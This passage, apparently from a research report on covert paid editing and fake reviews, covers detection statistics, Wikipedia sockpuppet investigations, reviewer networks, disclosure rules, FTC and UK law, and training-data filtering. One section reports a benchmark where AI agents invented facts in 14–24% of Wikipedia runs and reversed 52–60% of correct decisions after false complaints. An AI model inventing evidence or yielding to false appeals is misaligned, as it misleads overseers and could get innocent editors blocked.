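The program is as accurate as it sounds, but honest newcomers outnumber paid ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. The next table shows the same program's results for other shares of paid accounts.

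| Share of new accounts that are paid | Paid accounts flagged, per 10,000 | Honest accounts flagged, per 10,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

Nobody knows which row describes Wikipedia. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (Raszewski and De Kock, 2025) found it impractical to measure what proportion of accused accounts turn out to be sockpuppets, because Wikipedia does not archive the investigations of falsely accused accounts together.

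If a volunteer needs 20 minutes to look into each flagged account, the 590 accounts in the example take about 197 hours, or two hours for every paid editor found. That may still be worthwhile, because without the program a volunteer would have to look at 100 accounts, or 33 hours' work, to find one paid editor. The flags are useful for deciding whom to look at first.

These flags are a poor basis for blocking anyone. If Wikipedia acted on every flag, it would punish five innocent newcomers for each paid editor. A newcomer writing a first article about a local museum or a favourite band looks a lot like a paid editor, because both make few edits, stick to one subject and use warm language. A newcomer accused after a first contribution may not make a second, whereas a professional can open another account.

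Combining evidence helps a great deal when the tests make independent mistakes. If volunteers put the 590 accounts through a second test that was equally accurate and independent of the first, about 90 paid and 25 honest accounts would remain, and 78% of the flags would be correct. But tests that look at similar things make similar mistakes, so combining them would help much less than this calculation suggests. For example, the museum enthusiast's narrow interest would count against them both in a test of article choice and in a test of how their articles connect to others.

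The same arithmetic applies to signs of machine writing. A person who is right 90% of the time makes one mistake in every ten tags only if half the pages they look at are machine-written. If the share is 15%, close to Lebleu's estimate for new articles and drafts in early 2026, nearly four tags in ten will be wrong. Even with a 1% rate of false alarms, nearly one in five of the new articles that GPTZero flagged in the Princeton study were probably written by a person.

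### Sockpuppet investigations and CheckUser

When an editor suspects that one person or firm is running several accounts, they can open a sockpuppet investigation, naming the accounts and linking to edits that look alike. Two accounts may use the same odd phrase or edit the same obscure article within an hour of each other, or one may take up the other's argument after an administrator blocks the other account. Other editors comment, and the accused can reply. Raszewski and De Kock describe the process as largely manual, with users arguing their case before an administrator, who may add evidence from technical logs. If the administrator is persuaded, Wikipedia blocks the accounts and archives the case, and volunteers can review the accounts' other edits.

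The technical logs come from CheckUser, a tool that only a small group of vetted volunteers can use. It shows the network addresses an account recently edited from, and details of the browser and device. Two accounts that look unrelated may turn out to share both. Because these details are private, the volunteers normally report only how strongly the evidence connects the accounts. They also need a reason for each check, and may not search accounts in the hope of finding something.

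That restriction protects privacy and makes the results more reliable. Two accounts that already behave alike have a high chance of belonging together even before the check, as in the bottom row of the table. For random newcomers that chance would be low, as in the rows near the top, so checking them would turn up many pairs of strangers who share a university library or a mobile network.

CheckUser also has limits. Wikipedia keeps the data for only about three months, so an investigator who finds an older network has to rely on behaviour. The tool works best when one person runs all the accounts. Wiki-PR paid freelancers who found work through staffing sites, and people working from their own homes would not normally share an IP address. Investigators could still notice that the freelancers wrote for the same clients.

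Raszewski and De Kock tried to automate part of this work by comparing the short messages in which editors explain their edits, using data from 23,610 past investigations. Earlier programs had learned the general writing style of sockpuppets. Theirs trains on thousands of old cases, then adapts quickly to a new one by learning from the messages of a single accused account before classifying the others. This is closer to a real investigation, where nobody knows in advance which accounts belong together. The method had significantly higher precision than programs without this kind of training, so a larger share of the accounts it flagged were sockpuppets.

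The experiments left out more than two-fifths of the investigations, which had too few messages or too few ordinary edits for comparison. Sockpuppets often write little, which limits any method based on writing. Model-generated text also threatens these methods, because they rely on personal habits that a model doesn't share. The timing of edits and the choice of articles don't depend on who wrote the text.

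Outside researchers can reuse the investigators' decisions instead of judging for themselves whether anyone broke the rules. The Signpost describes a 2022 study of disinformation that started from the editors of an article whom Wikipedia had later banned. After removing three bots, the researchers had 86 suspicious accounts, and they mapped the other articles that two or more of them had edited. Because the method depends on bans, it can extend a known network but will miss one that nobody has begun to investigate.

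The Signpost's *2019 Picture of the Year, 200 French paid editing accounts blocked* (2020) reports that French volunteers posed as customers of firms that sold Wikipedia articles, and in May 2020 announced that they had shut down more than 200 accounts. They believed that 80 of these belonged to several French-language public relations firms. A purchase links an account directly to payment, however well the article is written. But test purchases cost money and time, and they work only on firms that accept customers they don't know. An agency that serves governments is unlikely to accept a test buyer.

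### Reviewers in common

Sellers on Amazon have a similar difficulty, because few of the site's customers are willing to write paid reviews. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, the follow-up to the Facebook study, uses this to find products whose sellers buy reviews, instead of judging reviews one at a time. The researchers compared the roughly 1,500 products from the Facebook groups with 2,714 competing ones.

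Researchers drew a network in which each product is a point and a line joins any two products with a reviewer in common, then measured each product's position in it. One measure, the clustering coefficient, is the share of a product's neighbours that are also neighbours of each other. If products A, B and C all use the same few paid reviewers, each is joined to the other two, which raises the coefficient. Another measure, eigenvector centrality, is high for products that share reviewers with other well-connected products. Ordinary products tend to score low on both because their reviewers come from millions of unconnected customers.

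The researchers trained a program on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest, using different kinds of information.

| Information used | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer network | 80% | 16% | 0.890 |
| Ratings, timing and other data | 75% | 14% | 0.874 |
| Words in the reviews | 56% | 7% | 0.857 |
| Images | 34% | 21% | 0.592 |
| All of these | 83% | 12% | 0.932 |

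Network data performed better than any other single source, though only by a small margin. Clustering and centrality alone did nearly as well as all the network measures together. The review text performed better than Hollenbeck's remark would suggest, but the reviews date from before ChatGPT. Language models can now write such text, so it may be a weaker signal today.

The researchers stress that the network program caught the most buyers, but the word-based program produced fewer than half as many false alarms at the settings in the table. In a larger test on Amazon's home and kitchen category, the method flagged about 1,500 of 65,000 products, according to UCLA Anderson Review. If that share, 2.3%, is close to the true share of buyers, about 10% of the network program's flags would be correct at those settings, compared with 16% for the word-based program. Amazon could make either program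 stricter, and would need to before punishing anyone.

The larger test also showed that a platform can find suspicious products without knowing any buyers in advance. The researchers had a program sort the 65,000 products into 20 groups by their network positions and other data. Two groups, with only 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of those that the trained program identified as buyers. Some of this agreement was built in, because the trained program also relies on network measures.

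To fake this signal, sellers would have to recruit reviewers who have never worked for other sellers, and better-written reviews don't increase the number of such people. The Facebook groups had about 368,000 memberships and 13,000 requests a day. Even if every membership belonged to a different person and every request needed only one review, sellers who used each reviewer once would run out of people in about four weeks. Many requests were probably repeats, but many sellers also wanted more than one review.

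Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to public data alone in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*. Their method identified 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they knew about from independent observation. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews it found, 87 belonged to products that sellers had promoted in the Facebook groups. The other 13 may be false alarms or campaigns that nobody saw being arranged.

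The method placed nearly one in five of Amazon's five-star reviews from 2023 in networks with strong signs of recruitment. Among five-star reviews with a verified purchase, the share was about one in eight. Some of these reviews may be honest, because a customer who was not recruited can review a product whose seller also recruits. But the figures show that the "verified purchase" label, which makes planting reviews expensive, does not prove that an opinion is independent. Because the data are public, regulators and journalists can run the same analysis without Amazon's help.

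Joshi and colleagues drew a network of Wikipedia articles that shared an editor and found that paid articles were less clustered than ordinary ones. The likely reason is that Wikipedia's regular contributors are a fairly small community who often edit the same pages, while paid editors arrive for one client's article and leave. An earlier study using a similar network found the opposite on Amazon, where paid reviewers overlap more than honest customers do, and the researchers expected paid reviews to cluster on other sites too. A program trained on one site could therefore flag the wrong people on the other.

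### Language models as investigators

Investigating an edit means reading it, checking the account's history, comparing other articles and deciding what to do. A software agent could in principle do all of this for a few cents. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) built 750 such tasks, in which the first page an agent sees often points to the wrong decision and the decisive evidence is elsewhere. The tasks cover Wikipedia, Reddit and the back office of an online shop. They are based on real cases, but many details are disguised or fictionalised, so the examples are not evidence about the companies they mention.

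In one Wikipedia task, an article about a Slovenian drug company reports that the national competition authority fined the company €4 million for restricting imports, and that the European Commission opened a review. A two-year-old account changes this to say that the company reached "a negotiated agreement" with regulators about distribution, and describes the edit as making the tone more neutral. The new sentence contains no praise, so an agent has to notice that the edit removed the fine and the Commission's review, that 85% of the account's 142 edits concern the pharmaceutical industry, and that the article on another drug company reports that company's fine in full.

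The correct decision is to flag the edit for discussion, which allows for doubt about who made it. The researchers label the account as affiliated with the industry, but a pharmacist who edits as a hobby could have the same record, and a volunteer reviewing the edit would not know which kind of editor made it. The missing fine is a reason to object regardless of who made the edit.

The researchers tested eight models from 2025 and early 2026: Gemini 3.0 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1, three sizes of Qwen-3, Mistral Large and Mistral Small 4. An agent could approve an edit, flag it, undo it or refer it to someone else, and received partial credit for an acceptable second choice. The average score was 45.6% on conflict-of-interest tasks. It was 10.2% on tasks where three accounts worked together on one article, while random choices would earn at least 25%. Each of those accounts' edits looked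 reasonable on its own, and the agents mostly accepted them. The agents scored 73.6% on harmless edits that carried an automatic warning, though this may be partly because they tended to approve edits.

Most of the agents never went beyond the article in question, so they did not see the accounts' histories. Hints about where to look led them to slightly more of the right pages, but did not improve their decisions on Wikipedia on average, and five of the eight models did worse. The benchmark tested only seven tasks in each category, so one task can change a category's average by as much as 14 points, and it limited each agent to 25 steps. Stronger models released since then may do better. The same eight models scored 76.2% on Reddit tasks about users from one forum descending on another, so their trouble on Wikipedia was not a general inability to recognise coordination.

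The agents also made up facts in 14% to 24% of the Wikipedia runs, depending on the model. In a sockpuppet investigation, an invented fact could get an innocent editor blocked unless a volunteer checked the agent's evidence. The researchers also tested appeals, using the Reddit and shop tasks. After an agent had decided correctly, they sent it a plausible but false complaint from the person who had lost. GPT reversed 60% of its correct decisions and Gemini 52%. Paid editors would have reason to send such complaints.

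## What have disclosure rules and laws achieved?

Finding a covert promoter does little good unless a rule allows a volunteer, a platform or a court to act. Wikimedia, the public relations trade and several governments have written such rules since 2012. The rules have helped in particular cases, but nobody has shown that any of them reduced covert promotion overall.

### Wikimedia's disclosure clause

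The Wikimedia Foundation proposed its disclosure rule in February 2014, four months after The Signpost exposed Wiki-PR. infoDOCKET's *A Proposed Amendment to Wikimedia Terms of Use Regarding Undisclosed Paid Editing* (2014) reprints the Foundation's reasons. The Foundation said that its terms of use already prohibited deceptive activities and that an editor who hid a paying client might also face legal trouble.

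The clause took effect that June. It requires editors to disclose their "employer, client, and affiliation" for any contribution for which they receive or expect compensation, as quoted in The Register's *Wikipedia insists paid editors reveal their bits in public* (2014). They can do this on their user page, on the article's talk page or in the edit summary, the short note logged with each change. Unpaid volunteers have nothing to disclose under the clause, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Terms of use/FAQ on paid contributions without disclosure*.

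Wiki-PR had defended itself by saying that it did "paid editing and not paid advocacy". The new wording removed that defence because it covers any paid contribution, neutral or not. But an employee who corrects the company's address during working hours arguably breaks the rule too, and The Signpost predicted that the Foundation would have to enforce the clause selectively to avoid catching well-meaning editors.

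The Foundation also let each project replace the clause with its own policy. According to Wikimedia Commons' *Divulgació de les contribucions pagades*, four projects had adopted a looser policy by February 2019, including Commons itself, the shared image library for Wikipedia articles. A publicist can upload a flattering photograph of a client there without disclosing anything, but must disclose when adding it to an English Wikipedia article. The French, Italian and Russian Wikipedias also wrote their own policies but kept the disclosure requirement.

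Since 2023, Wikipedia's terms of use have required anyone who advertises paid editing on another website to list, in the advertisement, the accounts they use for the work. Covert sellers will ignore this rule, but anyone can see the breach from the advertisement alone. A staffing site that wants to cooperate can then remove the listing.

It is hard to tell how much the clause achieved. Paid editors can disclose in any of three places, so nobody has a reliable count of disclosures. A bot keeps a public table of edit requests awaiting an answer from volunteers, but its length depends on how many volunteers are answering as well as how many companies ask. No published study appears to have compared the amount of undisclosed paid editing before and after June 2014.

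Undisclosed editing continued. Volunteers uncovered the Orangemoody network in 2015, more than 200 French accounts in 2020 and the Web3 Consulting network between 2020 and 2024. These discoveries don't show whether covert editing became more or less common, because a clear rule may lead volunteers to investigate more and block more accounts even if fewer people were editing covertly.

The clause did change what volunteers have to prove. Before 2014 an administrator usually had to argue that a text was promotional or that an account had deceived people. Now an undisclosed payment is enough, even if the text is neutral. The administrator still has to infer the payment, usually from the account's behaviour. The usual penalty is a block, and in the earlier cost example a replacement account cost the seller $50.

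### What the public relations trade promised

In June 2014, days before the clause took effect, about a dozen communications firms, including Edelman, Ogilvy and Burson-Marsteller, signed a joint statement on Wikipedia. William Beutler, founder of the consultancy Beutler Ink, organised the effort. The firms promised to follow Wikipedia's policies, investigate breaches within their own companies, and advise clients and colleagues to do the same. Nobody outside the firms checks whether they keep the promise, and the statement sets no penalty for breaking it.

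The Chartered Institute of Public Relations had published its guidance two years earlier. It advises practitioners to propose changes on talk pages instead of editing articles about their clients. The Institute can discipline its members, but membership is voluntary, so someone who edits covertly for a living has little reason to join.

Both documents also concern what a firm's own staff do, but an agency can keep its staff off Wikipedia and still pay someone else to edit. Insiders allege that Portland did this after its embarrassment over Stella Artois. Three signers of the 2014 statement, FleishmanHillard, Ketchum and Porter Novelli, belonged to Omnicom, which also held a majority stake in Portland. That isn't evidence against those three firms, but it shows that when some agencies in a group sign, their signatures don't cover the others.

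The promises probably did some good at the firms that made them. A large agency has well-known clients and a reputation to lose, and a junior employee asked to tidy up a client's article can now point to a written commitment. But the firms most willing to sign were probably the least likely to break the rules.

### English Wikipedia's rules on AI text

On 24 November 2025 the English Wikipedia also adopted a short guideline that editors should not use language models to generate new articles "from scratch" (quoted a few days later in a blog post by the programmer Willison). This left a large gap, since most promotional work for well-known clients changes existing articles.

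Wikipedia adopted a broader guideline in March 2026, after editors voted 44 to 2 for it. SiliconANGLE's *Wikipedia cracks down on contributors using AI to generate content* (2026) reports that the guideline prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model for light copyediting if a person reviews the changes and the model adds no information. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they are fluent in both languages. According to the guideline, models sometimes change a text's meaning when copyediting or translating.

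The Wikipedia guideline doesn't set specific penalties. Repeated misuse counts as disruptive editing, for which administrators can suspend or permanently ban an account, and the editor can appeal. Under the guideline, volunteers need more than stylistic evidence to impose sanctions, because some people naturally write like a chatbot. They should consider whether the text complies with Wikipedia's content policies and what else the editor has done recently.

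The guideline gives volunteers a second reason to remove an undisclosed paid editor's text, one that doesn't require proof of payment. A volunteer can object to how an article was written if it contains traces of chatbot use or cites sources that don't support it. This helps most against careless operators, and an editor who conceals a client is unlikely to admit to using a model.

The copyediting exception also gives such an editor a plausible excuse. If asked why a paragraph sounds like a chatbot, the editor can say they wrote it themselves and had a model correct the grammar. Volunteers can rarely disprove that from the text alone, and under the caution about style they are not supposed to try. Removing the exception would not help much, because the editor could deny using a model at all, and honest contributors who write English as a second language would lose a useful tool.

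Neither AI guideline applies to a promoter who only deletes criticism, as in the AGRA edits, or to a freelancer who writes an advertisement by hand.

A disclosed paid editor who follows the March guideline gives up the saving from machine writing, which was $170 an article in the earlier example, while a covert competitor keeps it. The guideline therefore slightly widens the advantage of working covertly, though the sum is small compared with the price of press coverage.

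### The American rule on reviews

Several governments have passed laws specifically about review sites, but not about Wikipedia. The table lists the main ones, along with the German law that a court applied to Wikipedia.

| Law | In force | What it bans | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on reviews and testimonials | October 2024 | Fake reviews, payment for a particular opinion, undisclosed reviews by insiders, some suppression of bad reviews | Federal Trade Commission, through the courts | $53,088 per violation |
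| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | April 2025 for consumer protection | Fake reviews, concealed incentives, services that supply them, publishing reviews without reasonable steps against fakes | Competition and Markets Authority, which can impose fines itself | 10% of worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if that is more |
| EU directive of 2019 | May 2022 | False reviews and endorsements, and claims that reviewers are real customers without reasonable checks | National authorities | At least 4% of turnover in the countries affected, for cross-border cases handled jointly |
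| German unfair competition law | Applied to Wikipedia in 2012 | Advertising disguised as something else | Competitors and associations, through the courts | An order to stop, with up to €250,000 for each breach of the order |

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) unanimously approved its rule on fake reviews in August 2024. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) lists six banned practices. A business may not write, sell, buy or spread reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's existence or experience, whether a person or a model wrote them. It may not pay for reviews on the condition that they are favourable or unfavourable. Officers, managers and employees must disclose their connection when they review their own company, and a company may not run a review site falsely presented as independent. The rule also bans using groundless threats to suppress bad reviews and selling or buying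 fake followers. Star ratings without text count as reviews.

Amazon's paid reviewers would fall under the second ban, because sellers refunded their purchases only if they left five stars. A Wikipedia article would generally fall outside the rule, which covers what customers, or people posing as customers, say about a product. To act against a covert encyclopedia edit, the FTC would have to use its older, general power against deceptive practices, which it applies to advertisements that imitate news reports.

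The FTC's older power already covered fake reviews, but its rule on them adds a penalty. The FTC needed one because in 2021 the Supreme Court closed the legal route the agency had usually used to obtain refunds for consumers. A company owes the penalty only if it knew, or plainly should have known, that it was breaking the law. The court deciding the penalty must also consider the company's ability to pay.

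The FTC was slow to use the rule. On 22 December 2025, 14 months after the rule took effect, it announced warning letters to ten companies it did not name. It had already invoked the rule once, in a case against a company called Growth Cave, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). That case was mainly about false promises of earnings, and the review allegation concerned testimonials from people who hadn't disclosed that they worked for the company. Inside Privacy's *FTC issues warning letters for violations of consumer reviews rule* nevertheless calls the letters the first public enforcement action under the rule.

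The template letter describes a business that paid its employees to obtain five-star reviews from friends and family, and collected reviews from people who had never used its services. DLA Piper infers from a reference to a "multi-office practice group" that at least one recipient may be a law firm or a medical practice. According to KJK's *FTC consumer review rule enforcement* (2026), the letters drew on consumer complaints and on information from the companies themselves. Recipients had five days to respond. Kelley Drye's *FTC warns companies of potential violations of the consumer review rule* (2025) notes that the FTC had not yet determined that any recipient broke the rule. Still, a letter makes a later penalty easier to win, since the recipient can hardly plead ignorance.

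A larger case came in October 2026, when the FTC (2026) announced that a federal court had temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics, an Ohio company that sold help to victims of sextortion, the threat to publish someone's sexual images. The complaint alleges that the company collected at least $60 million and didn't provide the help it promised. Smalley (2026), in *FTC: Company netted at least $60 million*, reports allegations that the company paid Uber drivers to post invented testimonials with staged photographs, and told dissatisfied customers that they would get a partial refund only if they removed their bad reviews. Customers paid between $1,499 and $20,000 for the first phase of the service, so one testimonial that brought in a customer could cover the cost of many others.

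In November the online clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allegations that it misled customers about delivery times, the origin of its cotton, and reviews, according to *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The settlement bars Shein from suppressing negative reviews. Shein did not admit liability. The money will compensate consumers. Because it covers all the allegations, it does not show how much the FTC thought the review allegations alone were worth.

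The FTC could have pursued much of this conduct without the new rule. The FTC (2025) sent nearly $2.4 million to customers of another clothing retailer, Fashion Nova, which it had accused of blocking negative reviews years before the rule existed. In the Growth Cave, Digital Forensics and Shein cases, the reviews were one allegation among several. DLA Piper reads the warning letters as a sign that the agency now intends to look for review violations directly, instead of acting on those it finds while investigating something else.

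### Would the penalty deter a seller?

The maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation is far more than one review is worth to a seller. If a seller expects a bought review to bring $30 in profit after its cost (an invented figure), buying it becomes unprofitable once the chance of paying the penalty exceeds about one in 1,770. The Facebook groups that researchers watched in 2020 carried about 13,000 requests a day, or 4.7 million a year. If each request represented one review, the FTC would have to penalise about 2,700 reviews a year to reach that chance, and a single large seller might have bought that many.

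This calculation is too favourable to the rule. Courts rarely impose the maximum, and a small seller could not pay it. If the amount collected averaged $500 a review, the chance of paying would have to be 6%, or about 285,000 penalised reviews a year. Many sellers on Amazon are based outside the United States, and a seller with one product and a disposable account can leave and return under another name. Shein, now based in Singapore, did settle, but it is a large company that needs the American market.

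Deterrence also depends on what sellers believe about the risk. A small dental practice that reads about a $53,088 penalty may stop asking employees for reviews from their relatives, although the chance of a lawsuit is tiny. The rule may therefore work best on ordinary businesses that began seeking such reviews without much thought, and the warning letters were apparently aimed at businesses of that sort.

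Researchers could get a first estimate of the rule's effect by applying the method of Overgoor and colleagues, which needs only public data, to Amazon reviews from before and after the rule took effect in October 2024. The Trustpilot data from Lerman and colleagues cannot provide an estimate because they end a few weeks after that date.

### Rytr and the makers of tools

The FTC's most disputed case about fake reviews was against Rytr, a company that had not posted any. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could produce 43 kinds of text, including emails, advertisements and, from April 2021, testimonials and reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, published in September 2024, a user typed in a few words, chose a tone such as "convincing" or "critical", and received a finished review. One user who entered "this product" and "dog shampoo" got a review written as if by a delighted dog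 owner, which said the pet now smelled better and shed less hair, although the user had supplied none of those details.

Twenty-four subscribers each used the tool to generate more than 10,000 reviews, more than any honest customer could need. One produced over 83,000 for moving companies, and another produced over 39,200 for imitation designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone. An unlimited subscription cost $29 a month, so the subscriber with the imitation goods paid less than a tenth of a cent per review.

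The complaint alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive others, which lawyers call "means and instrumentalities" liability. It also alleged that the service was an unfair practice because it was likely to cause substantial harm, had almost no legitimate use, and produced reviews that shoppers could not tell from real ones. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, argued that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", in remarks quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC to Settle Complaint Against Rytr for Enabling AI-Generated Reviews*. Rytr settled. According to the FTC's announcement, the commissioners approved the final order by three votes to two in December 2024. The order barred the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted as doing so.

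Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, opposed the Rytr case from the start (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2024). By December 2025 he chaired the FTC, and the White House had told the agency to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. The FTC set aside the Rytr order by a 2–0 vote on the same day it announced the warning letters.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says that courts and the agency have accepted the means-and-instrumentalities claim in at least three situations: when a company supplies others with deceptive marketing material, when its product is inherently deceptive, and when it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to deceive. The two commissioners found that Rytr fitted none of them. Its customers would have made any deceptive material, and a customer could honestly use the tool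 to draft a review and then edit it. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any fraud, or even that anyone had published one of the reviews. The order also rejected the unfairness claim because it lacked evidence of harm and did not compare the harm with the benefits. It repeated Ferguson's warning that the same theory would condemn the makers of "pencils, paper, printers, computers, smartphones" and other everyday tools.

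The lack of evidence that the reviews were published is a serious weakness. The investigators had records detailed enough to count each subscriber's reviews and list the businesses named in them. They could have searched public review sites for matching text, and even a few dozen matches would have made the case much stronger. The claim that the tool had almost no legitimate use was also too strong, since plenty of satisfied customers would like help wording a review.

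The comparison with pencils is weaker than it looks because a pencil maker never sees what people write, whereas Rytr's own records showed that one subscriber had generated tens of thousands of reviews for moving companies. Another had signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews of a business with the same name. Whether Rytr had "reason to know" depends on whether a company must look at such records, which the 2025 order does not settle. The order criticizes the complaint for not alleging knowledge, but does not specify what a company would have to notice to have that knowledge.

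Neither decision probably changed the supply of fake reviews much, because the 2024 order covered only services devoted to reviews or promoted for them, and anyone could get the same text from a general chatbot. The reversal matters more as a precedent. JD Supra's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability* argues that it gives marketers a ready-made defence against broad use of means-and-instrumentalities claims. When it announced the reversal, the FTC said it would keep pursuing those who use AI to break the law, and the reviews rule still covers a business that buys or posts machine-written fakes.

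### Britain and the European Union

By contrast, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans offering traders a service that helps them obtain fake reviews, as well as writing or commissioning the reviews. A product like Rytr's might well be covered if its seller advertised it for that purpose. The Act also bans reviews that conceal a payment or a free product, so an honest opinion can still be illegal if the reviewer hides the incentive.

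British law differs most from the American rule in what it requires of platforms. Any business that publishes reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes. A regulator can therefore act by asking what a site does to check its reviews, without identifying anyone who bought fake ones. This puts the duty on the company that can see the devices and payments behind an account.

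The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used a similar approach under the older law, which gave it no power to impose fines. It opened investigations into Google and Amazon in 2021 and obtained formal commitments from both in 2025. Google agreed to place warnings on the profiles of British businesses that had used fake reviews to raise their ratings, and to temporarily block new reviews of those businesses. Amazon agreed to act against sellers who buy reviews, including by banning them. The commitments alone are not evidence that shoppers now see fewer fake reviews.

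A government study published in 2023 estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews in three common product categories on shopping sites were fake. Repeating the study with the same method a few years after the Act would show whether that share had fallen, provided the method can still detect fakes now that AI models can write them.

The European Union acted earlier. Under its 2019 directive, it is always unfair to post or commission false reviews, or to claim that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check. A site that shows reviews must also explain whether and how it verifies them. The original 2005 law already treated posing as a consumer as always unfair, which covers a company that praises itself under an invented name.

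Shortly before the changes took effect, the European Commission and national authorities checked 223 large websites. For 144 of them, nearly two-thirds, the authorities could not confirm that the site did enough to ensure its reviews were authentic. This result describes how sites behaved before the changes, and it is weak evidence of how many reviews were fake, because a site may check its reviews carefully without explaining how, or describe an elaborate procedure that catches very few fakes.

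Researchers could test these laws by comparing countries, because the laws took effect at different times. The EU's changes took effect in May 2022, the American rule in October 2024 and the British ban in April 2025, and Amazon sells many of the same products in all three markets. If bought reviews fell on Amazon's German site in 2022 but not on its British one, the EU law would be a likely cause. A seller's reviews can appear on more than one national site, which would blur the comparison, but researchers could count only reviews by customers in each site's own country.

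### The Munich ruling on Wikipedia

These laws on reviews don't mention encyclopedias. The most direct ruling on Wikipedia came from the Higher Regional Court of Munich in May 2012, after a seller of incense products edited the German Wikipedia's coverage of such products and a competitor sued. The court held that the edit was disguised advertising, because readers expect an encyclopedia entry to be neutral and don't expect a company to have written it for business purposes.

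The company had pointed out that its involvement was visible on the article's discussion page, but the Munich court replied that an average reader doesn't look there. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline now cites the ruling as a warning to companies. But ordinary readers don't see any of the three places where Wikimedia's 2014 clause lets a paid editor disclose, so a company could comply fully with the clause and still, by the court's reasoning, be advertising covertly.

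It is safer for a company to propose the change and let a volunteer make it, since an independent person then decides what readers see. The legal question remains open if the volunteer copies the company's text unchanged, and the court did not have to rule on such a case.

The ruling has had little practical effect. It binds only the two parties, although other German courts can follow it. To bring a similar case, a competitor has to notice the edit, connect it to the company and decide that suing is worth a lawyer's fees. If the competitor wins, the court orders the company to stop, but a volunteer could have undone the edit in seconds. The case is still the standard example 14 years later, which suggests that few others have followed.

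Consumer law also protects people mainly as buyers. The Munich case involved two sellers of the same goods, so the link to sales was plain. But much of the work that Wilmot attributed to Portland's subcontractor concerned reputations, such as those of the Qatari government and an agricultural charity. Someone who reads a softened account of a country's human rights record has been misled but has not bought anything. Such edits probably fall outside laws on commercial practices, so Wikimedia's clause and the volunteers are almost the only check on them.

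### Do the rules reach only honest firms?

Critics of these rules argue that they mostly bind people who would have acted honestly without them. An honest agency declares its client and waits for a volunteer, who may refuse the request, while a dishonest one can offer faster service by ignoring the rule or hiring a subcontractor who does. The rules then make honest work more expensive and leave more business for covert sellers. Portland's alleged move from its own offices to an outside contractor is the best-documented example, but it began after bad press in 2012, before Wikimedia had its disclosure clause, so publicity seems to have been enough to cause it.

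Most of these rules account for intermediaries. Wikimedia's clause requires the names of both employer and client, the FTC rule covers buyers as well as sellers of reviews, and the British and European laws cover those who commission a fake. A client that hires a contractor therefore remains responsible, but is harder to identify. Volunteers could ban Web3 Consulting's accounts based on behaviour alone, but needed insiders to connect the accounts to Portland.

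Supporters of the rules reply that even if the rules don't deter dishonest firms, they give other people grounds to act. Wikimedia's lawyers could write to Wiki-PR in 2013 because its conduct broke the terms of use, and volunteers now remove undisclosed paid work without having to prove that each sentence is slanted. The British regulator relied on a statute to obtain its commitments from Google and Amazon. In July 2022, Amazon itself sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers. By Amazon's account, though, Facebook had already removed, without a lawsuit, more than half of the groups that Amazon had reported to it since 2020.

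The reply is persuasive where a platform holds the evidence and has to use it. It is weaker on Wikipedia, where volunteers do most of the enforcing and the Foundation knows little about an account beyond its edits and three months of technical data. Enforcers still need proof of payment, which has come from test purchases, as in France, or from insiders. Neither Wikimedia's clause nor the FTC's rule pays people who report a covert seller, and a freelancer who came forward would have to admit to breaking the rules too.

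## How does a biased page get into training data?

Volunteers and regulators act on a page while it is online, but a language model learns from a copy. Before training, the developer removes most of the copied text in several steps. Leading companies only outline these steps, so the best guide is a model whose makers released everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of such models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. The institute published the training text, called Dolma 3, and the programs that prepared it.

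### From a web page to training text

About 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 are web pages from Common Crawl. Ettinger and colleagues took 104 of its crawls, running through the end of 2024, and stripped out each page's code and layout, leaving plain text. The table shows what happened to the documents next.

| Step | Documents left | What happens to promotional text |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the crawls | 252.6 billion | |
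| Rules on web address, length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language | 38.8 billion | Crude advertising goes, fluent prose mostly stays |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | One copy stays |
| Removal of near copies | 9.8 billion | The latest version stays |
| Removal of passages that recur across pages | 9.7 billion | At least one copy of each passage stays |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | Depends on the page's score |

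Only about one document in 80 got through, although many of the others were repeat copies of the same pages.

Removing copies works against a promoter who pastes one paragraph into many sites, but not against a hundred differently worded reviews, which a model can now write for about a dollar. Removing near copies matters more for edits to an existing page. Ettinger and colleagues kept the version from the latest crawl, so if an editor cleans up a page before the crawler's last visit, the clean version replaces the biased one. If the biased sentence is still there, the earlier clean versions are discarded.

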